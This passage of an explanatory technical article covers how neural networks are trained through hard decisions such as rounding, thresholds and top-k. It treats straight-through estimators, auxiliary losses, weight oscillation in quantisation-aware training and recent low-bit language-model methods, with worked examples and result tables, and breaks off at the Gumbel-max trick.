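# Auxiliary losses and other ways to train through non-differentiable components

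## Why gradients stop at hard decisions

Most machine-learning models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time in whatever direction reduces its errors. The method works when small changes to those numbers produce small changes in the result. Many useful models break this condition because they contain a hard decision, a step whose output jumps or stays flat as its input changes. Examples include applying a threshold, rounding, picking the largest of several scores (argmax) and keeping the few largest (top-k). Quantised networks round their weights to save memory. Mixture-of-experts models use top-k to send each piece of text to a few of their many subnetworks. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into readable features, often apply a threshold to decide which features are active.

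Designers have found several ways to train such models anyway, but each changes the training so that it optimises something slightly different from what they want.

### Gradient descent and backpropagation

A model's adjustable numbers are its weights, and its main loss is a number that measures how far the whole system falls short of what the designers want. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Gradient descent repeats the update

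$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \gamma \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes all these derivatives at once. In the forward pass, software such as PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, runs the model and records every operation. In the backward pass it walks the record in reverse, from the loss towards the weights, and applies the chain rule: it multiplies the derivatives of the operations along each path and adds up the paths. Because the derivatives multiply, one zero on a path wipes out the signal for everything behind it.

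### Flat almost everywhere

The simplest hard decision is the step function, which outputs 1 when its input is at or above zero and 0 otherwise. At zero it jumps and has no derivative. Everywhere else it is constant, so its derivative is zero. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, follow this through an if-else statement that returns $g_1$ when a score $p$ is at or above zero and $g_0$ when it is below. Written as arithmetic, the output is

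$$f = \text{step}(p)\, g_1 + (1 - \text{step}(p))\, g_0,$$

and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\text{step}'(p)\,(g_1 - g_0)$. The difference $g_1 - g_0$ is what training needs here, since it measures what switching branches would change. The factor in front of it is zero.

The failure is easy to miss because the branches still learn. The loss falls and the rest of the model improves, while the selector (the part that makes the hard choice) stays where it started. The software also raises no error when the true derivative is zero. JAX's tutorial *Higher-order derivatives* shows the derivative of rounding at 3.2 as 0.0, which is correct. PyTorch also uses the true derivative wherever one exists, and raises an error in the backward pass only for less well-behaved operations such as random draws.

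Argmax behaves the same way in more dimensions, since raising a lower score doesn't change the output until it passes the highest one. *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026) describes top-k as a data-dependent threshold at the k-th largest score. With scores of 2.1, 1.7 and 0.4 and k = 2, the output is 1, 1, 0. Raising the last score to 1.6 leaves the output unchanged, but raising it past 1.7 flips the second and third entries at once.

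A jump in a function hinders gradient-based training more than a kink does. The rectifier, $\max(u, 0)$, has a kink at zero and no derivative there, yet networks full of rectifiers train well because the slope is 1 on the whole positive side. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) identifies the problem cases as functions that are mostly flat. The usual name for these components, "non-differentiable", is therefore slightly misleading, because the trouble comes from all the points where the derivative exists but is zero.

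Some selections block only part of the gradient. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) presents a version of the games console that gradients can pass through. It records which option was chosen in each selection and sends the gradient to that option's value. Colours and graphics bits therefore get exact derivatives, but a discrete index, such as the column where a character appears on screen, gets none.

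### One gate, many examples

A small case shows where the missing information went. A gate receives a score $z$ between 0 and 1 and opens when $z$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The loss on an example is 1 if the gate is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose scores are spread evenly, and that among examples with score $z$ a fraction $z$ call for an open gate. An open gate is then wrong with probability $1 - z$ and a shut one with probability $z$, so the expected loss, the average over all the examples that could turn up, is

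$$\int_0^\theta z \, dz + \int_\theta^1 (1 - z)\, dz = \theta^2 - \theta + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

| Threshold | Loss on example A (score 0.42, gate should be shut) | Loss on example B (score 0.55, gate should be open) | Expected loss | Slope of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.26 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

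On example A, the loss is 1 for thresholds below 0.42 and 0 at 0.42 and above. The slope is zero at every threshold in the table for both example A and example B. The expected loss, however, slopes down to a minimum at 0.5.

The slope of the average loss comes from examples that cross the threshold as it moves. With a thousand examples, moving the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 closes the gate for about ten of them. The gate should be open for about three of those, which are now wrong, and closed for about seven, which are now right. That is about four fewer errors in a thousand over a move of 0.01, a slope of −0.4. Backpropagation misses this slope because it differentiates the loss on each example separately at a fixed threshold, where no example is crossing and every gradient is zero. Averaging over a larger batch still gives zero. The gradient of the average loss usually equals the average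 of the per-example gradients, but the two can differ when the model makes a hard decision.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) bases a training method for sparse autoencoders on this gap. The method estimates the slope of the expected loss from the examples close to the threshold.

Averaging over random choices inside the model can also make the loss smooth. Let the model draw option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, where the probabilities depend smoothly on its weights, and let $f_i$ be the loss when it draws that option. The expected loss $\sum_i \pi_i f_i$ is then smooth even on a single example. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) gives its exact gradient as $\sum_i f_i \nabla \pi_i$, which requires running the rest of the network once for every option. Shah, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* that for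 $n$ independent choices among $k$ options, the number of runs grows as $k^n$. Ten choices among eight options give more than a billion combinations. The exact gradient therefore exists in principle, but practical methods use various substitutes for it.

### Stop-gradient and frozen weights

Most of those methods need control over where gradients go. A stop-gradient, also called detaching, passes a value forward unchanged and blocks gradients on the way back. Freezing leaves the path open but holds a set of weights fixed. With an encoder that feeds a head, which makes the prediction:

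```
loss = error(head(stop_gradient(encoder(x))), y)   # head learns, encoder does not
loss = error(frozen(head)(encoder(x)), y)          # encoder learns, head does not
```

Both lines compute the same number and differ only in which weights training on that number can change. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) uses the arrangement in the lower line, training an image encoder by passing gradients back through a language model whose weights stay fixed. A frozen copy is a variant in which the loss uses the current values of some weights without updating them, while another loss continues to train them. Gated sparse autoencoders, for instance, train their gate through a frozen copy of the decoder.

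Training may no longer minimise a loss once it contains a stop-gradient. JAX's tutorial gives an example from temporal-difference learning, a method that estimates future reward by moving the estimate for one situation towards a target, which is the reward received plus the estimate for the next situation. In the example, the standard update for three weights is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Differentiating the squared error in the ordinary way gives (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), which moves the first weight in the opposite direction. A stop-gradient on the target restores the standard update, but according to the tutorial, that update is not the gradient of any loss function.

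### Four kinds of workaround

Designers get past a hard decision in four ways, which they often combine.

- Invent a derivative: a straight-through estimator keeps the hard decision exact in the forward pass and gives up the true gradient, using a made-up pseudo-derivative in the backward pass.
- Soften the decision: a relaxation, meaning a smooth function that stands in for the hard one during training, keeps the gradient exact but gives up the hard model, so that training fits a system nobody intends to run.
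- Sample the decision and score the outcome: this keeps the hard choice, and keeps the gradient of the expected loss correct on average, but gives up precision, because any single estimate can be far off.
- Give the blocked part a loss of its own: an auxiliary loss keeps the hard decision and supplies an ordinary, exact gradient, but gives up the guarantee that the blocked part learns what the main loss rewards.

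Bengio and colleagues gave a different list of four methods: the straight-through estimator, sampling, and two ways of injecting noise so that some gradient gets through. All four get their training signal from the main loss.

In practice, these categories overlap. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) compares programs that learn if-then rules. Several use straight-through estimators, and one trains a soft model and reads the hard rules off at the end. Another uses gradient grafting, which runs a hard and a soft model together, takes the loss from the hard one and sends the gradient through the soft one. This amounts to a straight-through estimator with a carefully chosen pseudo-derivative. The choice of method can matter a great deal. *Lngram* (2026) describes a memory table whose addresses consist of thresholded bits. Training it with a plain straight-through estimator failed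 to converge, so *Lngram* instead compares what the table would return with each bit set to 0 and to 1.

### What counts as an unintended objective

Let $M$ be the main loss, computed with the hard decision and averaged over the data, and let $T$ be the function that training actually descends. A workaround introduces an unintended objective if different weights minimise $T$ and $M$, or if the same weights minimise both but the workaround makes training end at other weights. When the update is not the gradient of any loss, the point where the updates average to zero replaces the minimiser of $T$.

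In the gate example, the main and auxiliary losses have different minimisers. The gate's threshold never moves under the main loss alone, so its designers add an auxiliary loss, $(\theta - 0.75)^2$, which pulls it towards the score that a quarter of examples exceed. The threshold then settles at 0.75, where the expected main loss is 0.3125, compared with 0.25 at the best threshold. Minimising the sum of the two losses would give a threshold of 0.625, but it doesn't settle there because the main loss gives it no gradient. Giving the auxiliary loss a smaller weight only makes the threshold take longer to reach 0.75.

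Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the designers wanted. If they could open the gate on only a quarter of examples, 0.75 is the right answer and the extra term reflects a trade-off they chose. Sparse autoencoders also have an openly chosen trade-off, set by a coefficient that determines how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for fewer active features. An L0 penalty counts the active features directly. A count has no usable gradient, so an L1 penalty adds up the features' sizes instead. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that it therefore penalises large values as well as numerous ones, and that this harms reconstruction. The designers chose to limit the number of active features, so the pressure towards small values is an unintended objective.

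Path effects are harder to see because they don't appear in the formula for the loss. Bengio and colleagues worried about units that are almost always off. Such a unit rarely receives a gradient, so it can stay off for a very long time even if the loss would be lower with it on. Shah and colleagues saw something similar in a small autoencoder that encoded each image of a handwritten digit as four choices among eight codes. Standard straight-through estimators left many of the codes unused, although nothing in the reconstruction loss favors unused codes. A version with separate settings for randomness in the forward pass and the spread of gradients in the backward pass used about 7.9 of the eight codes.

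Noise in the gradient differs from bias. A noisy estimate that is right on average still points towards the minimiser of $M$, and more samples or smaller steps will reduce the error, but averaging does not remove a bias. *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (2026) compares the two in a test where gradient descent has to recover a known set of scores by matching a selection layer's output. With hard selections in the forward pass and a relaxed layer's gradient in the backward pass, training never reached the true scores. A version that sampled its selections, and was therefore noisy, did almost as well as a fully relaxed layer. The test is harsh on hard selections, since the target output came from the relaxed layer and a hard layer could not have reproduced it exactly.

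A biased gradient estimator can train a better model than an unbiased one. Bengio and colleagues compared estimators on a digit-recognition network in which 2,000 gating units switched parts of the computation on and off. The straight-through estimator, which they called "clearly" biased, reached a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the methods they tried. The sampling estimator, which they had proved unbiased, reached 1.89%. The difference amounts to 50 of the 10,000 test images, and they reported only one figure per method.

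## Straight-through estimators and quantised weights

The straight-through estimator, a biased method, has become the most common way to train networks whose final weights can take only a few values. A 4-bit weight can take at most 16 values and a 2-bit weight at most four. Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022) note in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* that rounding a trained network to 8 bits loses little accuracy, but that rounding after training works badly below 4 bits. Quantisation-aware training instead rounds the weights throughout training, so that the network can adapt to the rounding.

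### The algorithm

Quantisation-aware training keeps two versions of every weight. The latent weight $w$ is an ordinary high-precision number that gradient descent adjusts. The quantised weight $\hat w$ is the one the network computes with:

$$\hat w = s \cdot \text{clip}\big(\text{round}(w/s),\, n,\, p\big),$$

where $s$ is the spacing of the grid and $n$ and $p$ are its lowest and highest levels. Each training step then runs as follows.

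1. Round every latent weight to get $\hat w$.
2. Run the network with $\hat w$ and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate as far as $\hat w$, which gives the ordinary derivative $\partial L / \partial \hat w$.
4. Use that number as the derivative with respect to $w$, as though rounding had a slope of 1.
5. Update $w$.

When training ends, the designers keep $\hat w$ and throw $w$ away.

The identity version of the estimator uses a slope of 1 everywhere. The clipped identity uses a slope of 1 inside the range of the grid and 0 outside it, which matches the true slope of the clipping step. Its drawback is that a latent weight outside the range gets no gradient from the loss.

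In code the whole method takes one line:

```
q = stop_gradient(hard - soft) + soft
```

With `hard = round(w)` and `soft = w`, a latent weight of 0.7 gives the rounded value in the forward pass, since 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. In the backward pass, the stop-gradient makes the first term a constant, so the gradient is the slope of `soft`, which is 1. Any other smooth function can replace `soft`, and its slope then becomes the pseudo-derivative.

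### From the perceptron to language models

The idea is older than backpropagation. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, trace it to the perceptron, a single-layer classifier from the 1950s whose output passes through a step function. The perceptron rule changes each weight in proportion to (target − output) × input. Backpropagating a squared error through the step as if its slope were 1 gives the same rule.

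Geoffrey Hinton extended the trick to networks with several layers in a 2012 lecture, and Bengio and colleagues named it the straight-through estimator a year later. Bengio's group noted that the pseudo-gradient has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but not necessarily after it passes back through more than one layer. They also tried multiplying it by the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped version of the step, but got better results without this factor.

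Hubara and colleagues used a clipped straight-through estimator in 2016 to train networks in which both the weights and the activations (the neurons' outputs) were +1 or −1. *TernaryLM* (2026) traces work that restricts only the weights, from BinaryConnect, which classified small photographs with weights of ±1, to BitNet, which brought such weights to language models. BitNet b1.58 added zero as a third value, so each weight carries about 1.58 bits. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) distinguishes these language models, which are trained with low-bit weights, from models converted to low-bit weights after training.

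### When the pseudo-gradient points downhill

Several later papers repeat the claim that the estimator is biased, but what "biased" means depends on the setting. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) separates two uses of the estimator's name. In the first, the designer replaces a missing derivative with a constant. In the second, the neurons fire at random with known probabilities, and the estimator approximates the gradient of the expected loss. Bias is clearly defined only in the second case. Nagel and colleagues argue that comparing the pseudo-gradient with a full-precision gradient can mislead in ordinary quantisation-aware training, because there is no randomness to average over and the latent weights never enter the forward pass. A more useful test is whether the updates lower the loss of the rounded network.

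Yin and colleagues proved that they can, in a small model with quantised activations and ordinary weights. The network computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i \,\text{step}(z_i \cdot w),$$

where the $z_i$ are patches of the input, and $w$ and $v$ are the weights of its two layers. A network of the same form with weights $w^*$ and $v^*$ supplies the correct answers, and the loss is the squared error. As in the gate example above, the expected loss has a useful slope even though the loss on each input is flat in $w$.

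Their test is the inner product between the average pseudo-gradient and the true gradient of the expected loss. If it is positive, a small enough step against the pseudo-gradient lowers the expected loss. With the slope of a rectifier as pseudo-derivative (1 for positive inputs, 0 for negative ones), the inner product for $w$ is

$$\frac{\sin\theta}{2(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\lVert w\rVert}\,(v \cdot v^*)^2 \;\ge\; 0,$$

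where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^*$. Yin and colleagues then show that, with a small enough learning rate, the expected loss falls steadily and training converges to a saddle point or a minimum, which may be only a local one. The same holds for a clipped rectifier, whose slope is 1 only between 0 and 1.

The identity fails this test of convergence even though its inner product with the true gradient is twice the rectifier's, because a usable pseudo-gradient must also vanish where training should stop. At a local minimum where $w$ points the opposite way from $w^*$, the average identity gradient is generally nonzero, so the updates continue and the loss starts to rise. However, that minimum is a poor one in this model, and the formula for the identity gradient gives zero at the best solution. The proof alone therefore doesn't show that the identity moves training away from good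 solutions.

Experiments on deeper networks do show it. Yin and colleagues trained image classifiers with low-bit activations and changed only the pseudo-derivative. They used LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, and ResNet-20, a deeper network that they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

| Pseudo-derivative | LeNet-5, 2-bit | ResNet-20, 2-bit | ResNet-20, 4-bit |
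|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 98.49% | 46.52% | 54.16% |
| Rectifier | 99.24% | 48.05% | 86.59% |
| Clipped rectifier | 99.23% | 88.39% | 91.24% |

They then continued training from the two better 4-bit ResNet-20 solutions, using the identity as the pseudo-derivative and a tiny learning rate of 0.00001. Training loss and validation error both rose substantially within 20 epochs (passes through the data). The loss function had not changed, so the pseudo-derivative alone drove training away from solutions with low training loss.

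A poor choice of estimator can also limit accuracy less obviously. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) studies networks built from devices with random outputs. It reports that using the identity as the estimator in the hidden layer kept test accuracy below roughly 93%, while using another estimator in that layer and keeping a straight-through estimator at the output gave more than 98%.

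The proof by Yin and colleagues assumes unlimited data and inputs drawn from a Gaussian or another rotationally symmetric distribution. *Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (2020) extends the theory to activations with more than two levels and to classes that no flat boundary can separate. In *Beyond Discreteness* (2025), Jeong, Xin and Yin worked out how much data a two-layer network with binary weights and activations needs for training to reach the best solution. In their experiments, the method failed on general non-Gaussian data but worked again once they normalised the data. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) addresses how well two-layer networks perform on new data, which reaching a minimum of the training loss does not guarantee.

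For quantised weights, the exact shape of the pseudo-derivative matters less than these activation results suggest. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024) bounds the gap between training with a custom pseudo-derivative and training with the plain one at a rescaled learning rate. The gap can be small because a positive pseudo-derivative depends only on the latent weight's own value, so it changes the size of that weight's updates but not their sign. Since the network uses only the rounded value, training with a custom pseudo-derivative and small steps amounts to plain straight-through training on a stretched number line. Activations differ between examples, so a custom pseudo-derivative there gives some examples more influence than others, which can change the direction of the gradient for earlier weights.

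### A weight that never settles

A single weight is enough to show what straight-through training optimises. Suppose a model rounds a weight $w$ to 0 or 1, and the loss is $(\text{round}(w) - 0.6)^2$. The loss is 0.36 at 0 and 0.16 at 1, so the designers want a 1. The pseudo-gradient is $2(\text{round}(w) - 0.6)$, which is −1.2 when the weight rounds to 0 and +0.8 when it rounds to 1. Gradient descent therefore pushes $w$ up from below the rounding boundary at 0.5 and down from above it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at 0.43:

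| Step | Latent weight | Rounded weight | Loss | Pseudo-gradient | Next latent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.36 | −1.2 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.16 | +0.8 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.36 | −1.2 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.16 | +0.8 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.16 | +0.8 | 0.43 |

After five steps the latent weight returns to its starting value, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The rounded weight is 1 on three of every five steps, because the upward and downward pushes cancel at that share (0.4 × 1.2 = 0.6 × 0.8).

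The rounded weight then averages 0.6, which matches the target exactly. But the designers can't keep the average, only the value the weight has when training stops. At two out of five stopping points, that value is 0, the worse of the two options.

If the weight spends a fraction $p$ of its time at 1, the average pseudo-gradient is $2(p - 0.6)$. This is the slope of $(p - 0.6)^2$, so the unintended objective is exactly the loss of the *averaged* weight, which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. The average of the actual losses is $0.36 - 0.2p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$.

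The learning rate affects only how far the latent weight swings, so lowering it does not stop the oscillation. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight repeats the same five-step pattern between 0.493 and 0.509. Nagel and colleagues derive the general rule for a target at distance $d$ from the nearest grid value, with grid spacing $s$. The pseudo-gradient is $s/d - 1$ times as large on the far side of the boundary as on the near side, and the weight completes $d/s$ cycles per step. Here $d$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 1, so the ratio is 1.5 and the weight completes two cycles every five steps.

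### Oscillation in trained networks

Nagel and colleagues found the same behaviour in MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, when they trained it with 3-bit weights on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. At the end of training, about 5% of the weights were still oscillating, and in the layer they plotted, many latent weights had clustered at the rounding boundaries.

Part of the accuracy loss comes from batch-normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's output using its mean and variance and keep running averages of both for the finished model. When weights jump between levels, those averages no longer match the final network. Recomputing them after training raised accuracy from 64.97% to 69.50% at 3 bits and from 68.99% to 71.01% at 4 bits, but only from 71.79% to 71.89% at 8 bits. It made almost no difference to ResNet-18, where each output sums over many more weights, so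 individual jumps average out.

The rest of the damage occurs because training stops on an arbitrary combination of levels, as in the toy example. To test this, Nagel and colleagues took the trained 3-bit network and redrew each oscillating weight at random, with the probability of each level proportional to the time the weight had spent there. The redrawn networks had an average training loss of 1.3547, against 1.3566 for the original, so the combination that training had ended on was no better than a random draw. The best draw reached 1.3391. Searching directly for a good combination lowered the loss to 1.3070 and raised accuracy from 69.50% to 70.12%.

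They also tried two ways of stopping the oscillation during training. Damping pulls each latent weight towards the grid value it currently rounds to by adding an auxiliary loss, $\lambda(\hat w - w)^2$ summed over the weights, with a stop-gradient on $\hat w$. Freezing tracks how often each weight reverses direction and, once that frequency passes a threshold, permanently fixes the weight at the grid value where it has spent the most time. The table gives their results for 3-bit MobileNetV2, averaged over three runs.

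| Training method | Weights oscillating at the end | Accuracy | Accuracy after recomputing the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 4.93% | 64.97% | 69.50% |
| Damping, constant λ = 0.001 | 0.21% | 66.99% | 69.96% |
| Damping, constant λ = 0.01 | 0.01% | 68.04% | 68.57% |
| Damping, λ rising from 0 to 0.001 | 1.63% | 68.79% | 70.37% |
| Freezing, constant threshold of 0.01 | 0.06% | 69.12% | 69.18% |
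| Freezing, threshold falling from 0.04 to 0.01 | 0.04% | 69.97% | 70.33% |

Strong damping from the start nearly eliminated oscillation but left the network less accurate than training without damping and recomputing the averages. The toy weight shows how this can happen. At the boundary, damping adds a pull of strength $\lambda$ towards whichever side the weight is on. When $\lambda$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, the pull is stronger than the downward push from 1 but weaker than the upward push from 0, so the weight settles on 1, the correct value. Above 1.2, the pull is stronger than both pushes, and a weight that starts at 0 stays there. Damping thus adds an unintended objective, to keep weights where they are. Applying it late, when most weights have settled, limits the harm.

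Both fixes gained nearly a point over recomputing the averages alone. Damping lengthened training by about a third, while freezing added almost no time. The gains were larger with the activations also quantised to 3 bits. Accuracy was then 67.8% with damping and 67.6% with freezing, against 65.3% for LSQ, the standard method they built on, and 71.7% for the full-precision network.

Changing the shape of the pseudo-derivative would not have stopped the oscillations. Nagel and colleagues examined several published variants that scale the gradient according to where the latent weight lies between grid values. Near the boundary the scaling is almost constant, so it only makes the oscillations smaller, as a lower learning rate would.

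### Separate temperatures for the two passes

When a model chooses among several options, straight-through training usually uses a softmax to turn the options' scores $l_i$ into probabilities proportional to $\exp(l_i/\tau)$. A high temperature $\tau$ spreads the probabilities evenly, while a low one concentrates them on the top score. In the standard version, the model draws an option from these probabilities in the forward pass and uses the slope of the same softmax in the backward pass.

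Shah and colleagues used separate temperatures for the forward and backward passes of their autoencoder. Raising the forward temperature makes the model explore more but also makes the gradients noisier. When the backward temperature is low, the leading option gets a strong signal and the others get almost none, so options that fall behind tend to stay behind.

The best temperatures differed sharply between the forward and backward passes and from task to task. The autoencoder did best with a forward temperature of 2.0 and a backward temperature of 0.5. A network that learns which of 16 logic gates to place at each position did best with 0.1 and 2.0, and a clothing-image classifier with two layers of 200 on-off neurons did best with 0.1 and 0.7. With those settings, 11% of the classifier's neurons received negligible gradients at the end of training, compared with 47% for a single shared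 temperature and 60% for straight-through Gumbel-softmax, a sampling variant that the next section explains.

The two-temperature method had some advantage from the start, because tuning two settings gives a search more chances to find a good result than tuning one. For the clothing classifier, Shah and colleagues searched a grid of temperature pairs that included the single-temperature method as a special case. Extra tuning is less likely to explain the autoencoder result, because none of the older methods converged reliably even after Shah and colleagues tuned their temperatures and learning rates.

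### Checking the pseudo-gradient against the loss

Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, correct the pseudo-gradient by measuring the loss directly. A zeroth-order method nudges all the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\epsilon$ along a random direction $u$, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the losses:

$$\frac{L(\theta + \epsilon u) - L(\theta - \epsilon u)}{2\epsilon}\, u.$$

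This method needs no derivative. On the toy weight at the rounding boundary, an upward nudge gives a loss of 0.16 and a downward nudge gives 0.36, so the estimate correctly pushes the weight towards 1. In a large network, however, the updates for millions of weights all depend on one pair of losses, so the estimate is extremely noisy.

Their method, FOGZO, therefore tests a direction that is mostly the straight-through one. With $\hat g$ the pseudo-gradient scaled to length 1 and $s$ a random sign, it replaces $u$ with

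$$v = \sqrt{\beta}\, s\, \hat g + \sqrt{1-\beta}\; u.$$

The pseudo-gradient contributes more to the update when moving along it produces a larger measured difference in the loss, and contributes almost nothing when the loss doesn't change. The mixing ratio $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls slightly, which adds a small random component to the direction late in training, when oscillation is worst. Each step requires two extra forward passes.

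Yang and Aamodt choose the size of the nudge from the noise that a given pseudo-derivative implies. For the identity, this is uniform noise of up to half a grid step either way. Adding it before rounding makes the average rounded value equal the original value, so the slope of 1 is exact for the average output of that one rounding operation. But training needs the average *loss*, which can differ from the loss at the average rounded value. For the toy weight, the average loss is $0.36 - 0.2p$, while the loss at the average is $(p-0.6)^2$. Measuring the whole model's loss under noise avoids substituting one for the other, although it gives the gradient of a smoothed loss, not of the quantised loss itself.

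FOGZO's gains depend heavily on the baseline. With one fixed grid spacing for the whole model, FOGZO raised the accuracy of DeiT-Tiny, a small image model, with 2-bit weights from 62.72% to 70.06% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When each layer learned its own spacing, as in LSQ, the straight-through estimator alone reached 72.76% and FOGZO reached 72.92%, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. ResNet-50 improved from 82.81% to 83.67%, while ResNet-18 on full ImageNet fell from 66.51% to 66.13%.

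Yang and Aamodt also compared the methods on language models at equal training time, by giving the plain estimator more data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After 3.7 hours of training, a model with 30 million parameters outside its word-embedding table reached 37.93 with FOGZO used for the last 30% of training, and 38.25 with the plain estimator. Using FOGZO for only the last 10% made practically no difference.

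### Low-bit language models in 2026

Work on large language models in 2026 has turned to the mismatch between computing the gradient at the rounded weights and applying the update to the latent ones. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, argue that this mismatch is useful. In their account, full-precision training ends in a nearly flat basin with steep walls. If the grid spacing is about as wide as the basin, rounding a finished model can put it on a wall even though better grid points lie nearby. A gradient computed at the rounded weights reflects the slope of the wall, so the updates point partly towards the basin and eventually return the rounded weights to it.

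*Beyond Shadow Weights* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which all three of those researchers co-wrote, reports a case that the basin picture doesn't fully cover. The team trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, at 2 bits. The loss of the latent weights, run without rounding, rose substantially during training, while the loss of the rounded weights stayed much lower. Training had improved the rounded model at the expense of the latent weights, which are discarded afterwards.

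A small learning rate does not guarantee progress when weights are rounded. In ordinary gradient descent, smaller steps make each change safer, but with rounded weights they make a jump to the next level less likely without making the jump any smaller.

Their method, QAR, drops the latent weights and moves each quantised weight up or down one level at random, with a probability that grows with the size of its gradient. If the probability is proportional to the gradient's size, the toy weight still spends 60% of its time at 1. QAR can also multiply the probability by a power of the gradient's size, which favours large gradients more strongly. Xu and colleagues chose the eighth power for 2 bits on the larger model they tested. With that power, the ratio of 1.5 between the toy weight's two pushes becomes $1.5^9$, or about 38, and the weight would spend about 97% of its time at 1 if it belonged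 to a large group whose average stayed steady.

On that larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, QAR cut peak training memory by 26.3% at 2 bits. Its perplexity on web text was 201.90, against 358.89 for ordinary quantisation-aware training, but both models were badly damaged, since the 8-bit versions scored about 11. At 4 bits the ordinary method was slightly better, at 14.15 against 14.41. The memory saving is therefore better established than any gain in quality.

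Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, report much stronger 2-bit models. They try to shrink the gap between the two sets of weights by choosing a better grid at every training step. Ordinary quantisation-aware training stretches the grid from the smallest to the largest weight in each group, so one outlier coarsens it for all the others. QUASAR tries 15 ranges, from the full width down to 30% of it, and clips whatever falls outside. For each range it fits the grid's spacing and offset by least squares, then keeps the candidate with the smallest error

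$$\sum_i h_i\,(r_i - w_i)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the rounded weight and $h_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient, a cheap measure of how strongly the loss depends on that weight. The backward pass is the usual straight-through one, and the search lengthens each training step by 1.4%.

Counathe and colleagues trained the quantised models to imitate the predictions of the full-precision originals. The table shows average scores on reasoning, coding and long-text benchmarks, including those of the best of the four other quantisation-aware methods they tested.

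| Model (score at full precision) | Bits | Best other method | QUASAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (68.4) | 2 | 21.5 | 34.8 |
| | 3 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| | 4 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (41.8) | 2 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| | 3 | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| | 4 | 41.1 | 41.0 |

There is little left to gain at 4 bits, where the Qwen model scored 65.7 with GPTQ, which quantises a finished model without retraining it. At 2 bits the GPTQ version scored 1.8, and even QUASAR recovered only about half of the original model's score.

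They also compared QUASAR with a 4-bit version of Gemma-4 E4B that Google produced by quantisation-aware training. In one 4-bit format, QUASAR averaged 35.8 and Google's model 34.0. In another, both averaged 35.6. Google has not disclosed its training data or computing budget, so this comparison of finished models is only weak evidence about the training methods.

In an ablation on the 2-bit Qwen model, most of the improvement came from the search over ranges, and less from the weighting by $h_i$. Counathe and colleagues attribute the benefit to a pseudo-gradient that better matches the latent weights. This explanation calls for caution, because in the 2-bit run by Xu and colleagues the latent weights had become a poor model that was not worth matching. A better-placed grid also improves the rounded network directly, and the ablation does not separate this effect from any improvement in the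 gradient.

Training can also use low-precision gradients, which extends the compute savings from the finished model to training itself. Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026), in *Quartet II*, do this with NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that recent Nvidia chips support. The usual way to round a gradient without bias is to round up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the original value. Their alternative is also unbiased and has less than half the error of random rounding. They tested it by training language models with up to 1.9 billion parameters on up to 38 billion tokens (word fragments) of text.

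## Softened and sampled choices

Relaxation and sampling change what the model does during training, so they do not need the straight-through estimator's made-up derivative. Their gradients are correct, at least on average, for the softened or randomised model, but designers usually deploy a different model.

### The Gumbel-max trick

Suppose a model picks option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw, so the first step is to separate the randomness from the probabilities. The Gumbel-max trick does this by drawing a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each option, turning it into Gumbel-distributed noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and picking the option with the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$.

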